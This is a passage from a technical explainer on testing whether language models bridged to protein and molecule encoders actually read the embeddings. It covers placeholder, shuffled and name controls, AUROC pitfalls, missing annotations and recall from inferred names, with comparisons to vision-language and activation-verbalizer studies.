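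It is less clear why this would hurt molecules more than proteins. The training pool had about 34,000 molecules and 184,000 proteins, so 170,000 examples come to about five per molecule but less than one per protein. The molecule annotations also covered a narrower range of subjects. Either difference could encourage specialisation, but the study didn't vary them separately, and it trained each of the main connectors only once. Training protein connectors on 34,000 proteins with fewer kinds of annotation would help settle the question.

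Other work on molecules has found similar results. *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (2025) compared a mapping that required no training with linear connectors trained on molecule descriptions in three ways. All three connectors did worse, including at predicting solubility, which the descriptions were not written to teach.

Training can make a system worse at reporting something that was present throughout its training. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) taught copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then trained other copies, called readers here, to answer questions about the first copies' internal vectors. A reader trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of cases in the clearest condition, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model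 with a different secret word and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside the readers that failed to name it. These readers were fine-tuned language models, not connectors, so the mechanism may differ, but the result shows why a poor answer after training is weak evidence that the information is missing.

A tester who wants to explore what information an encoder captures should therefore keep both the aligned connector and the finished one, and try the new questions on both. If the aligned connector does better, as it did on most of the untrained molecule questions, the finished connector's score understates the information the embedding can provide.

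### A fair comparison with probes

Golkar and colleagues compared the answers of the bridged model, using their larger connector, with supervised linear probes on the same embeddings. The two did equally well on trained questions in both domains. This result doesn't show whether the connector is acting as a classifier or conveying the embedding faithfully. Either would produce it, because the embedding limits both.

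On the new protein questions, the bridged model's AUROC was 0.88 and the probes' was 0.96, meaning that the bridged model put 12% of pairs in the wrong order and the probes 4%. The comparison is unequal because each probe had been trained on labels for the property it was tested on, while the bridged model had to work out from the question's wording what to look for. The probes' score shows what can be recovered with labels. The gap of 0.08 combines the effect of having no labels with any information lost in the connector and any failure by Kimi to use what it received.

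The connector and the probe weren't matched on the trained questions either. About 20% of the protein connector's 170,000 examples, or about 34,000, were yes-or-no questions, and these were spread across all the trained properties, whereas a probe's labelled examples all concern one property. But the connector also learned from written descriptions, and it used an MLP while the probe was linear.

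The LIP study doesn't report two further baselines that would make its transfer scores easier to interpret. The first would test how well the probes fitted to the trained questions rank proteins on a new question. If the probe for "located in the nucleus" already reached 0.88 on a question about eukaryotes, the bridged model could have reached its 0.88 using information about location alone. The second would fit probes for the new question with 10, 30, 100 or more labels to find how many they need to match the bridged model. The bridged model saves a biologist little labeling work if 20 labels are enough, but far more if the probes need 5,000.

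The control tasks that Hewitt and Liang designed for probes would also show how readily a connector learns arbitrary answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends pairing such a control with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features. The control's results still need careful interpretation, because a connector may easily learn random answers for whole classes of protein just because the encoder separates the classes well. Consistent with this, *Probing via Prompting* reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the researchers replaced a trained model with a random one.

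### Missing annotations

In the LIP data, a "No" usually means that the database lacks the annotation, not that anyone has checked. Suppose a share ε of the supposed negatives are really positives that nobody has annotated, and suppose the omissions are random. A model would rank an annotated positive above one of these hidden positives only half the time. If its true AUROC is A, the measured value is

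A′ = (1 − ε)A + ε/2.

If 20% of the examples labeled negative are actually positive, a perfect model scores an AUROC of 0.90, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82. Missing annotations could therefore partly explain why the protein connectors scored 0.92 rather than 1. They are less likely to explain the metabolite result, where the best of the three connectors scored 0.57. More than 80% of the supposed non-metabolites would have to be metabolites to lower a true AUROC of 0.90 to that score.

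Biologists have studied human, mouse and yeast proteins much more closely than most others, so missing annotations often reflect a lack of study. This bias can raise a model's score as well as lower it. If the proteins annotated as binding magnesium come mostly from well-studied organisms, a bridged model that conveys only lineage will rank many of them correctly. Comparing positives and negatives from the same organisms would remove this shortcut. A biologist would still have to check a sample of the highest-scoring negatives to find out how many the database has missed.

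## Control runs that remove, swap or replace the encoder's output

The language model may guess the answer to a question from its wording, even when nobody has taught the connector that answer. The embedding may also contribute only the protein's length or its mix of amino acids. Control runs test for both possibilities by repeating the same questions about the same proteins while changing what goes into the slot.

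### Five runs and what each can rule out

If the score falls sharply in one of these runs, the tester can reject the explanation in the third column.

| Control | What the tester does | Explanation that a lower score rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Asks the question with nothing injected | The question alone is enough | Whether any embedding, right or wrong, would help as much |
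| Shuffled embedding | Injects another protein's embedding and keeps the question and reference answer | The connector helps equally whichever protein it receives | Which property of the right protein mattered |
| Untrained encoder | Trains a new connector on embeddings from a copy with random weights | The encoder's architecture is enough without training | Which part of the encoder's training helped |
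| Raw input as text | Puts the amino-acid sequence in the prompt in place of the embedding | The language model could do as well without the encoder | Whether a language model that reads sequences better would catch up |
| Simple features | Trains a new connector of the same design on length and composition | Those features are enough | Other shortcuts, such as protein family |

A name control, which puts the object's name in the slot as text, tests whether the language model is answering from memory.

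In the LIP study's placeholder run, Golkar and colleagues inject nothing into the slot. This removes both the embedding and the constant b that the connector adds for every protein, from which the language model may have learned how to handle the question. Injecting the average embedding separates the two effects. After rescaling, the average embedding is a list of zeros, so the connector writes only b. Any further gain from the right embedding must come from how the protein differs from the average.

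When the encoder's output is removed, the rest of the prompt should stay the same. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three sets of questions with the images removed, both with and without telling the model that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three sets when they told the model and asked for a guess. Adding a placeholder such as "no embedding is available" to the prompt could therefore lead researchers to underestimate how much the model can do without one.

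If training has changed the language model, the tester should also put the questions to the original version, because the changed one may do worse on text alone. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the language model Vicuna, did worse than Vicuna on exam questions in plain text.

On a single yes-or-no question, the placeholder prompt is the same for every protein, so the AUROC is always 0.5. The placeholder run is more useful for accuracy, written descriptions and scores that pool several questions. A pooled AUROC can exceed 0.5 without any embedding, because the language model may score "yes" higher for enzymes, which are common, than for toxins, which are rare. Golkar and colleagues avoid this by computing an AUROC for each question and averaging the results.

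The last three controls take more work because each needs a new connector, trained on the same examples and for the same number of updates as the original. A connector fitted to ESM-C's embeddings won't work on vectors from an untrained copy, so reusing it would produce a low score regardless of what information those vectors contain. The simple features, length and composition, come to only 21 numbers, so a linear connector has far fewer parameters for them than for an embedding of 2,304 numbers. Adding the 400 shares of adjacent amino-acid pairs, or using an MLP, makes the comparison fairer and more demanding.

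*Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* shows how much the raw-text run can change a conclusion. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B a few molecules with known values and asked it to predict the values of others. On all five datasets, random noise gave lower errors than real embeddings padded with zeros to fit. On the solubility dataset ESOL, the typical error was 1.41 with noise and 1.73 with padded embeddings. Adjusting the mean and spread of the embeddings to match the language model's own vectors reduced the error to 1.19, so the model was using some information from them. But the error was 1.16 when the molecules were written as text, and text also beat every method of inserting vectors on the other four datasets.

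### The information-access gap

Yes-or-no scores don't cover questions that ask for a description. For these, Golkar and colleagues measure how well the language model predicts a reference answer. Let L be the average of −log p over the reference's tokens, as in the connector's training but with every token counted equally. They compute L for object i with its own embedding and again with another object's. The information-access gap is

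Δᵢ = Lᵢ(shuffled) − Lᵢ(own).

If the gap is positive on average over many objects, the language model predicts the reference better with the right embedding than with a wrong one, so it must be using information specific to the object.

A model can have a positive gap and still write a false answer. Suppose the reference answer is that a protein is found in the nucleus. The model gives the word "nucleus" a probability of 1% with a shuffled embedding and 10% with the right one, so the loss on that word falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, and the gap is positive. But if the model gives "cytoplasm" a probability of 60% in both runs, it will still probably write "cytoplasm". The calculation also supplies the correct earlier words at every step, whereas a model writing by itself continues from its own words, including any mistakes.

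The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its sign. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses an image with the best possible model that ignores it. They prove that the difference in average loss is exactly

I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. The same holds if V is a protein embedding. The information-access gap tends to be larger, because a shuffled embedding can mislead a model that would have been more cautious without one.

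For example, suppose half of all proteins bind DNA, and a model always puts 90% probability on one answer and is right for 90% of proteins. Its average loss is 0.47 bits. Without any embedding, the best possible loss is 1 bit, so the embedding supplies 0.53 bits. With a randomly chosen wrong embedding, the model is just as confident but right only half the time, and its loss rises to 1.74 bits. The gap between the losses with the right and wrong embeddings is 1.27 bits, more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no answer can carry. An overconfident system can therefore have a larger gap than a cautious one that uses the embedding equally well. To estimate how much information the embedding supplies, the tester can compare the loss with the right embedding to the loss of a version trained without embeddings.

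### Reading a full set of scores

Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test proteins bind DNA. A system that always outputs "No" is right about the other 800, so its accuracy is 80%. But it ranks no protein above another, so its AUROC is only 0.5.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question. It was right on 59.7% of questions about whether a finding was present, because the finding was usually present. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases, was 50.0%.

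The next table continues the invented example. In every run except the first two, the system says Yes for 200 of the 1,000 proteins.

| Run (invented results) | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 80% | 0.50 |
| Placeholder | 80% | 0.50 |
| Embedding of a random other protein | 68% | 0.50 |
| Embedding of another protein from the same broad structural class | 74% | 0.66 |
| Sequence as text | 78% | 0.76 |
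| Length and composition, new connector | 80% | 0.79 |
| Untrained encoder, new connector | 82% | 0.82 |
| Right embedding | 90% | 0.92 |

With the placeholder, the language model answers No to everything and is right 80% of the time. With a random other protein's embedding, accuracy drops to 68%, because the 200 Yes answers now fall on proteins at random and only 40 of them are right. A system that follows whatever embedding it receives should score lower with a wrong embedding than with the placeholder. The right embedding improves accuracy by 10 points over the placeholder, so the 22-point difference between right and shuffled embeddings overstates the benefit of having an embedding.

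Replacing the encoder's output with the output for another input from the same structural class gives an AUROC of 0.66, which is the score achievable from the class alone. A tester can repeat this run with narrower groups, such as families, without training anything.

The sequence as text reaches 0.76, so this language model does better with the embedding than by reading the letters. Length and composition reach 0.79, but their accuracy of 80% is the same as always saying No, which is a good reason to report both measures. The untrained encoder, the strongest control, reaches 0.82, so training the encoder reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 18% to 8%. Part of this difference could be variation between training runs, so the tester should train each connector several times with different random starts before relying on it.

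### Why word overlap rewards generic descriptions

Many studies score a written description by counting the words, or short runs of words, it shares with a reference. Protein descriptions follow a few standard patterns, so an answer can get a high score without any correct facts. Suppose the reference is "Catalyzes the transfer of a phosphate group to a protein in the nucleus" and the answer is "Catalyzes the transfer of a methyl group to a protein in the cytoplasm". The answer shares 11 of the reference's 13 words, or 85%, but names the wrong chemical group and the wrong location. The correct answer "A nuclear protein kinase" shares only two words.

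Training can make this worse. If a connector learns only that many descriptions begin with "Catalyzes the", the language model will write a sentence with that opening for most proteins and score well on average.

A shuffled control can reveal generic descriptions, because they fit the wrong protein almost as well as the right one. The tester shuffles the embeddings among the proteins, generates descriptions from them, and scores those descriptions against the original references. If the average overlap is 0.44 with the right embeddings and 0.41 with shuffled ones, only 0.03 of the overlap depends on which protein the system received. A version that takes less compute reuses the descriptions already written and compares each with another protein's reference. The other protein should come from a different family, since related proteins may correctly have the same description.

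The information-access gap has a related weakness. In the phosphate example, the right embedding would mostly affect the probabilities of "phosphate" and "nucleus", so averaging over all 13 words dilutes the effect. Computing the gap on the informative words alone gives a clearer result, if the tester chooses those words before seeing the outcome.

### How well vision-language models do without the image

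Researchers in visual question answering noticed years ago that models could score well from the question alone. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues measured the same effect with a frozen language model by replacing the images with black ones. More recent measurements show that the effect persists, though its size varies greatly between tests.

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with images. This ratio makes the models look less dependent on the images than they are, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% by guessing without them would count as keeping 63%. Individual results also varied. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% with images and 32% (335 correct answers)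 in one run without them. It kept less than half of its accuracy but still beat the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

In one study, the most useful control was a language model trained on the questions and answers alone. This was a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a large set of chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every multimodal system tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The questions evidently contain patterns that give away many answers, and a multimodal system trained on them could learn the same patterns. For a bridged model, the equivalent control is to train only the connector's constants, so the system learns from the same questions without receiving any embeddings.

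One proposal is to remove every question that at least one of the compared models gets right without its image. On MicroVQA, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of that drop comes from the selection, because the filter removes questions on which a model's default answer happens to be right. A model that still falls back on that default will score below chance on the rest, so the filtered score understates how well the model sees.

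Other tests depend much more on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), several open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten kinds of material. A model therefore needs a separate image-free score for each set of questions.

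A drop to chance accuracy can also hide how the model is answering. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 50% when the researchers removed the images, and that without them it answered No every time. If No had been the right answer to 80% of the questions, it would have scored 80%.

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several replacements for the image, including a plain grey rectangle and a real photograph that didn't match the question. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

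| Question | Right image | Grey image | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right? | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below? | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| In front or behind? | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model needs the image to tell left from right, but the image makes no difference for above and below. Liao and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "above", but always giving that answer would score only 50%, so the question's wording must also help, perhaps because lamps are usually above tables. For front and behind, the model does worse with the image than without it, so it uses the image but interprets it wrongly. A test that looks only for a drop in accuracy when the image is removed would miss this.

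### Swapping in an object with a known label

If the score changes when the image is removed, the cause could be the lost evidence or the unusual input. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how large the effect of an unusual input can be by replacing every radiograph with a photograph of a cat. The multimodal systems that normally used the image either declined to answer or said No. They therefore kept their correct No answers, but this does not show how they had originally reached them.

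To avoid this, the researchers replaced each radiograph with another patient's. One replacement had the same label for the finding in question, and the other had the opposite label. Let a be the share of originally correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap, and f the share that change after the opposite-label swap. Their measure is

f − (1 − a).

A system that ignores the image has a = 1 and f = 0, so it scores 0. A system that changes its answers at random also scores about 0, because it changes them equally often after both kinds of swap. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the label changed and 25.7% when it didn't, for a score of 22.7 points. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers depended slightly on which image it received but hardly at all on whether the finding was present.

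A tester can do the same with proteins by replacing a DNA binder's embedding first with another binder's and then with a non-binder's. The replacements should match the original in length and, where possible, family. Lotfinia and colleagues had a similar problem with X-rays that showed different views. When they used only replacements with the same view, the scores of the systems that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5 points, so the view did not explain the effect.

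A model that passes the placeholder test can still fail the swap test. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or didn't match the question. The trained models stopped inventing answers for blank images, and most of their remaining failures involved real but wrong images of the same kind. A protein system could similarly learn to detect an empty slot but still answer when given the embedding of an unrelated protein.

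### Changing one property of an embedding

Swapping the whole object changes many properties at once, but with images a tester can change only the relevant part. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred the region that each question asked about and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the examples, depending on the model and test. In a check on one model, blurring the whole image left only about 6% of examples unchanged, so the method can detect an effect. However, a blurred dog may still be recognisable as a dog, so a small change in the probabilities doesn't prove that the model ignored the region.

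An embedding has no region for DNA binding, but a tester can edit it along the probe's direction w (of length 1), as in amnesic probing. Let e be the embedding of a protein that binds DNA. To give it the value of a non-binder with embedding e_B, the tester computes

e′ = e + (w · e_B − w · e) w.

The new embedding e′ has the same component along w as e_B and is otherwise unchanged. Using the average embedding instead of e_B erases the property, at least along w. The tester then injects e′ and asks about DNA binding, length and location. The answer about DNA binding should move towards No, while the others should stay the same.

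The cautions about amnesic probing apply here too, including the need to compare the edit with random edits of the same size. If the connector is linear, the tester can also check whether the edit reaches the language model. The edit changes the connector's output by a multiple of Ww, so if Ww is close to zero, the connector discards the direction before it reaches the language model.

A negative result also needs evidence that the intervention could have worked. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Zhaoning Zhang tested two vision-language models that had to match shapes or points across two images. A probe could read an answer from their internal states, but removing or amplifying the directions it used changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, no more than random edits of the same size. Pushing the state towards a different answer at the same layer changed some responses, and did so more often than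 random pushes, so the layer could affect the answer.

A positive result can also mislead. Liao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from about 59% to 79% by strengthening the above-or-below direction inside the model, but the same edit raised accuracy by 19 points when the image was plain grey. The edit had strengthened a bias that suited the test questions, rather than helping the model use hidden visual knowledge. A tester who improves a bridged model by editing its states should therefore repeat the edit with the placeholder and with shuffled embeddings.

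### When the edit creates an abnormal state

In real proteins, properties such as DNA binding and positive charge tend to occur together. An edit that removes only the binding component can therefore produce an embedding with the binding value of a non-binder and the charge of a binder. Perhaps no real protein has such an embedding, so the system's response to it may be a poor guide to how the system handles real proteins.

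*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move a network's internal states outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the unmodified system never uses.

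Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways inside language models. Interventions optimised to produce a given answer tended to use these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity in individual units, compared with about 30% on one task in Qwen2.5-7B. The danger varies a lot between models, but it is a reason to take w from a probe fitted to labels rather than search for the direction that most changes the language model's answer.

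The usual check compares edited states with normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how much each edit changed the states' direction and length, and compared both changes with the natural variation between prompts. Edits at a neighbouring position moved the states about as far but had a much smaller effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption was an unlikely explanation for the larger effect. In the LIP design, only the direction is informative, because the mixing rule fixes the length. The tester should also check whether e′ is about as close to its nearest real embeddings as a held-out protein's embedding is.

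Swapping real embeddings avoids the need to edit vectors. Golkar and colleagues did this to test whether a bridged model could tell which compounds take part in a reaction that a protein catalyses. They took two known pairs, P₁ with C₁ and P₂ with C₂, and exchanged the compounds to make two mismatched pairs. They then compared each known pair with both mismatched pairs, each of which shared either its protein or its compound. A system that scored proteins and compounds separately, as f(P) + g(C), would get exactly two of the four comparisons right, because a preference for C₁ over C₂, for instance, would help with P₁ and hurt with P₂. When the proteins and molecules were both absent from the connectors' training data, Kimi got about 57% of the comparisons right with the standard connectors, and 75% with larger encoders and four-token MLP connectors. The first result is only slightly better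 than chance, but the second is good evidence that the answers depended on the combination of protein and compound.

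## When the language model names the object and answers from memory

Parvalbumin beta is a small muscle protein and one of the main causes of fish allergy. Suppose a tester gives a bridged model this protein's embedding and asks whether it can cause allergies in people. ESM-C was trained on amino-acid sequences, not to predict how the human immune system responds. But the embedding may be distinctive enough for the language model to recognise a parvalbumin, and the language model's training text covers fish allergy. The language model can then answer Yes from memory, much as Frozen named the Wright brothers when given a picture of an aeroplane.

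The shuffled and placeholder controls don't detect this kind of recall. When the language model is given another protein's embedding, it arrives at a different name and recalls different facts, so the score drops just as it would if the model had read the property from the embedding. Recall is useful to someone who only wants correct answers about well-studied proteins, but it is much less useful for a protein that nobody has written about. It shows only that the encoder makes the protein recognisable.

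If recall explains everything, the score for question q and embedding e has the form

s(e, q) = r(n(e), q),

where n(e) is the name that the language model infers from the embedding and r is what it recalls about that name. This makes two predictions. Putting the inferred name in the prompt in place of the embedding should leave the scores about the same, and two proteins with the same inferred name should get the same score. The LIP study includes a test related to each.

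### Language models that treat the slot as a name

When the language models in the LIP study reasoned before answering, they regularly treated the slot as if the user had typed a protein's name there. In one example from Golkar and colleagues, the embedding came from parvalbumin beta, and the model's reasoning repeated the prompt with "Parvalbumin beta" in place of the slot. In another, the embedding came from the spider toxin U5-hexatoxin-Mr1a, but the reasoning referred to a protein called "Biotin-16-XX", which sounds more like a laboratory reagent. The model can therefore infer the right name from an embedding, but it can also give a wrong one without any sign of doubt.

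The connectors' training never required an object's name, but the alignment stage may have encouraged this behaviour because it uses the language model's states at names as targets. It is unclear whether using states from descriptions instead would make the language model less likely to treat the slot as a name.

### Replacing the embedding with the inferred name

To test the first prediction, Golkar and colleagues gave the language model an embedding and asked it to reply with only the protein's name. They then replaced the embedding with that name and asked the usual yes-or-no questions. They kept every protein in the comparison, even when the name was wrong. The mean AUROC was lower with the inferred names than with the embeddings for all three language models.

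This rules out the simplest version of recall, in which the model infers one name and uses nothing else. But Golkar and colleagues point out that some of the inferred names were wrong, and that a wrong name could lower the score even if the right one would have been enough.

The result is also compatible with recall over several candidate names. Suppose an embedding leaves the language model with three candidates, to which it gives probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first is a protein that rarely binds DNA, so the model would answer Yes with a probability of 10%. For each of the other two it would answer Yes with a probability of 90%. If the model weighs all three, the probability of Yes is

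0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.58.

If the language model first has to write down one name, it will probably pick the first candidate, and the probability of Yes falls to 0.10. In this example the model answers better from the embedding than from the name, but everything it used about DNA binding still came from memory.

A tester can check for this by sampling, say, twenty names for each protein, asking the question about each name and averaging the probabilities of Yes. If the average does as well as the embedding, recall over several names is enough to explain the score. The LIP study doesn't report this check.

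The name control measures how much the language model can answer about a protein from its correct database name, so wrong guesses at the name don't affect the result. But some names contain the answer, such as "DNA-binding protein HU", and others, such as "Uncharacterized protein" followed by a code, contain almost no information. The embedding could also score higher than the name, because it may hold information that no name conveys.

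### Proteins that share a name

The second prediction is easier to test with database names, because Swiss-Prot often gives the same name to corresponding proteins from different organisms. For example, animals and fungi both have a protein named cytochrome b. Golkar and colleagues grouped proteins with identical names and tested whether the embedding could still distinguish the members of a group. They used four questions about lineage and one about whether the chain has more than 320 amino acids.

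Their measure, within-name concordance, works like AUROC but compares only proteins with the same name. For each question, they pair every positive case with every negative case that has the same name. A pair counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. They then average over all the pairs, pooled across names.

Suppose the question is whether a protein comes from an animal, and one group contains cytochrome b from two animals and three fungi. The animal proteins score 1.2 and 0.3, and the fungal proteins score 0.5, −0.1 and −0.8. The animal protein scores higher in five of the six animal-fungus pairs (all but 0.3 against 0.5), so the concordance is 5/6, or 0.83. If the language model had only the protein's name, all five proteins would get the same score, every pair would be a tie, and the concordance would be exactly 0.5.

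With embeddings, mean concordance was above 0.5 for both lineage and length with all three language models, and Kimi K2.6 did best on both. This is stronger evidence than the replacement test because even the correct name can't distinguish proteins that share it, so something in the embedding other than the name must have influenced the answers.

Comparing proteins that share a name doesn't rule out recall altogether. The language model may recognise "cytochrome b from a yeast" rather than just "cytochrome b", and then recall that yeasts are not animals. The embedding would still have to convey something about the organism, so recognising lineage differs little from reading it. The difference matters more for length. If the animal version of a protein tends to be longer than the bacterial version, a model that recognises the family and the kind of organism can guess the length without reading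 it from the embedding. Comparing proteins that share both a name and a lineage would remove this shortcut.

Only groups with both positive and negative cases count, which also limits the number of useful groups. Pooling gives large groups much more influence. A group with 50 positives and 50 negatives supplies 2,500 pairs, while the cytochrome b example supplies six. Golkar and colleagues account for this in their error bars by resampling whole groups instead of single pairs, but a few common names could still dominate the average.

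Proteins with the same name vary in lineage and length, but usually not in function. If one binds DNA, the others nearly always do too, so the test has few same-name pairs with different answers to the questions biologists ask most often. The results for lineage and length don't show that the answers about DNA binding depended on anything beyond the name.

Mutations are a better test of function. Golkar and colleagues compared pairs of mutations in the same protein, where the database labels one as harmful and the other as harmless, or one as destroying the protein's function and the other as preserving it. Both mutations share the protein's name, so the name can't distinguish them. Replacing ESM-C 600M with a version ten times larger raised scores substantially with all three language models, which is hard to explain if the answers came from the protein's name. However, the connectors had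 been trained on mutation questions, so they may have learned to classify mutations themselves.

### Reasoning before answering

In the LIP study, reasoning before answering made the language models' answers about embeddings worse, although it usually helps with difficult questions. Golkar and colleagues asked the models to reason briefly, with a limit of 200 tokens, and then compared the probabilities of Yes and No as before. For all three language models, the AUROC averaged over the protein connectors was lower after reasoning than for direct answers. When Kimi K2.6 received the protein's true name as text, with nothing injected, reasoning raised the mean AUROC by 0.03.

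Golkar and colleagues suggest that the language model turns the unfamiliar input into a familiar name and then reasons mainly from that name, leaving the rest of the embedding unused. This fits both the examples in which the reasoning mentions a name and the drop in scores when a name replaces the embedding. After writing "Parvalbumin beta", the model can reason from ordinary text instead of from the slot, which is unlike anything in its original training.

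The token limit is another possible explanation. Golkar and colleagues kept the cases that reached 200 tokens, so some answers came from unfinished reasoning. The true-name result suggests that brief reasoning isn't harmful in itself, at least for Kimi. But a model may spend more of its tokens working out what a strange input is, as in the parvalbumin example, where the reasoning returned to the prompt. It would then run out of tokens more often with an embedding than with a name. Reporting the share of unfinished answers in each condition, or repeating the test with a limit of several thousand tokens, would settle this.

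A more direct test of the explanation would be to give the model only the name it inferred and ask it to reason. If the model reasons mainly from that name, it should score about the same as when it is given the embedding and asked to reason. A higher score with the embedding would mean that the reasoning still used something beyond the name.

For now, a tester should score direct answers and collect the reasoning separately. The tester can then check any name the model guesses in its reasoning against the real one. If the answers are right much more often when the name is right, the model is probably recalling many of them, although proteins that are easy to name may also be easy to classify.

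### Language models that describe other language models

The same problem arises when one language model describes the internal vectors of another, and researchers have studied it in more detail there. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* calls the model under study the target and the model that writes the descriptions the verbalizer. It tests two existing methods. Patchscopes inserts one of the target's vectors into a verbalizer that has had no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the vectors of all the tokens in a text, and fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about those vectors.

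The first test, taken from earlier work, had six tasks. In one, the target processes text about a country and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. The baseline was an ordinary language model given the text itself and no vectors. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT got 64% right on average, Patchscopes 38% and the baseline 64%. With Ministral-8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. A verbalizer can therefore score well even if it gets only the identity of the country from the vectors, because it can supply the currency from memory.

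The researchers then tested whether the vectors held enough of the text for this. They trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from the target's vectors. Given the vectors of all the tokens, this model recovered the texts almost word for word. An ordinary Llama model then answered from memory, with only the reconstructed texts as input, and got about 64% right on average, the same as LIT.

Neither experiment shows that LIT works this way, since both routes lead to the same answers. To tell the routes apart, the researchers needed facts that the target had learned and the verbalizer had not. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game, and trained the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave the target "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer about that person.

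There were three versions. In the original, each person's facts fit the stereotypes attached to their name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigned the facts among the people. The fantasy version used made-up names, countries and foods, and included a person from Veloria whose favourite sport is zephyrball. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Version | Country, text only | Country, LIT | Other five facts, LIT |
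|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 1–42% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 0–8% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The shuffled version shows that LIT was mostly guessing from names, although on the original version it seems to read the target's vectors far better than the text alone would allow. When the researchers marked LIT's answers about the shuffled target against the original, stereotyped countries, 94% were correct, compared with 3% against the countries the target had learned. Part of LIT's lead on the original version also comes from the scoring, which counts only the first 20 tokens and so penalises the wordier baseline. On the fantasy version, where stereotypes don't help, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six facts.

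The zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers confirmed that the fantasy target had learned its facts, since it correctly completed sentences about people's countries 86% of the time and about their favourite board games 50% of the time. But a model can store a fact in its parameters without computing it every time the name appears. In a related experiment with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per question, linear probes on the target's vectors got only 18% to 38% right. The sentence "My name is" may not have caused the target to compute much about the person, which would have left little for the verbalizer to read.

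The researchers also reversed the set-up, giving the facts about 160 of the 200 people to the verbalizer and none to the target. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target should have had nothing correct to report. LIT got 12% to 45% right, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24% to 50%. There were so few possible answers that guessing would explain the lowest scores, but probably not the highest. The verbalizer seems to have answered from its own training, either because it recognised names or because it had learned which answers were common.

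Later work shows that verbalizers can sometimes do better. *Activation Oracles* reports tests on 20 copies of the language model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The score is low, but memory can't explain it. The verbalizer had trained on about a million examples of several kinds, all using vectors from the original Gemma, so nothing in its training linked a copy to its secret word.

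In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's vectors in words and a third to reconstruct the vectors from the descriptions. The descriptions were often right about the theme but wrong about the details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for instance, a description might name a king the text never mentioned. A bridged model could make the same kind of mistake by recognising the right protein family, picking the wrong member and reporting facts about that protein.

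These results apply only partly to protein and chemistry encoders. In the PersonaQA experiments, which used invented people, both methods started from a text that contained the person's name, and the target and the verbalizer were versions of the same model. ESM-C receives no names. Someone might be able to reconstruct the amino-acid sequence from its embedding, but a sequence is much less useful to a language model than a sentence about a country. Results from two versions of the same model are also a poor guide to results from different models. When the researchers trained LIT to read Llama's vectors with Ministral, its accuracy on the six original tasks was between 0% and 20%.

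A sequence-only encoder, however, has no access to the literature, so any fact found only there must come from the language model or the connector's training. Here too, if the language model could answer a question correctly from the object's name, a correct answer is poor evidence that it read the property from the embedding.

### Tests that separate recall from reading

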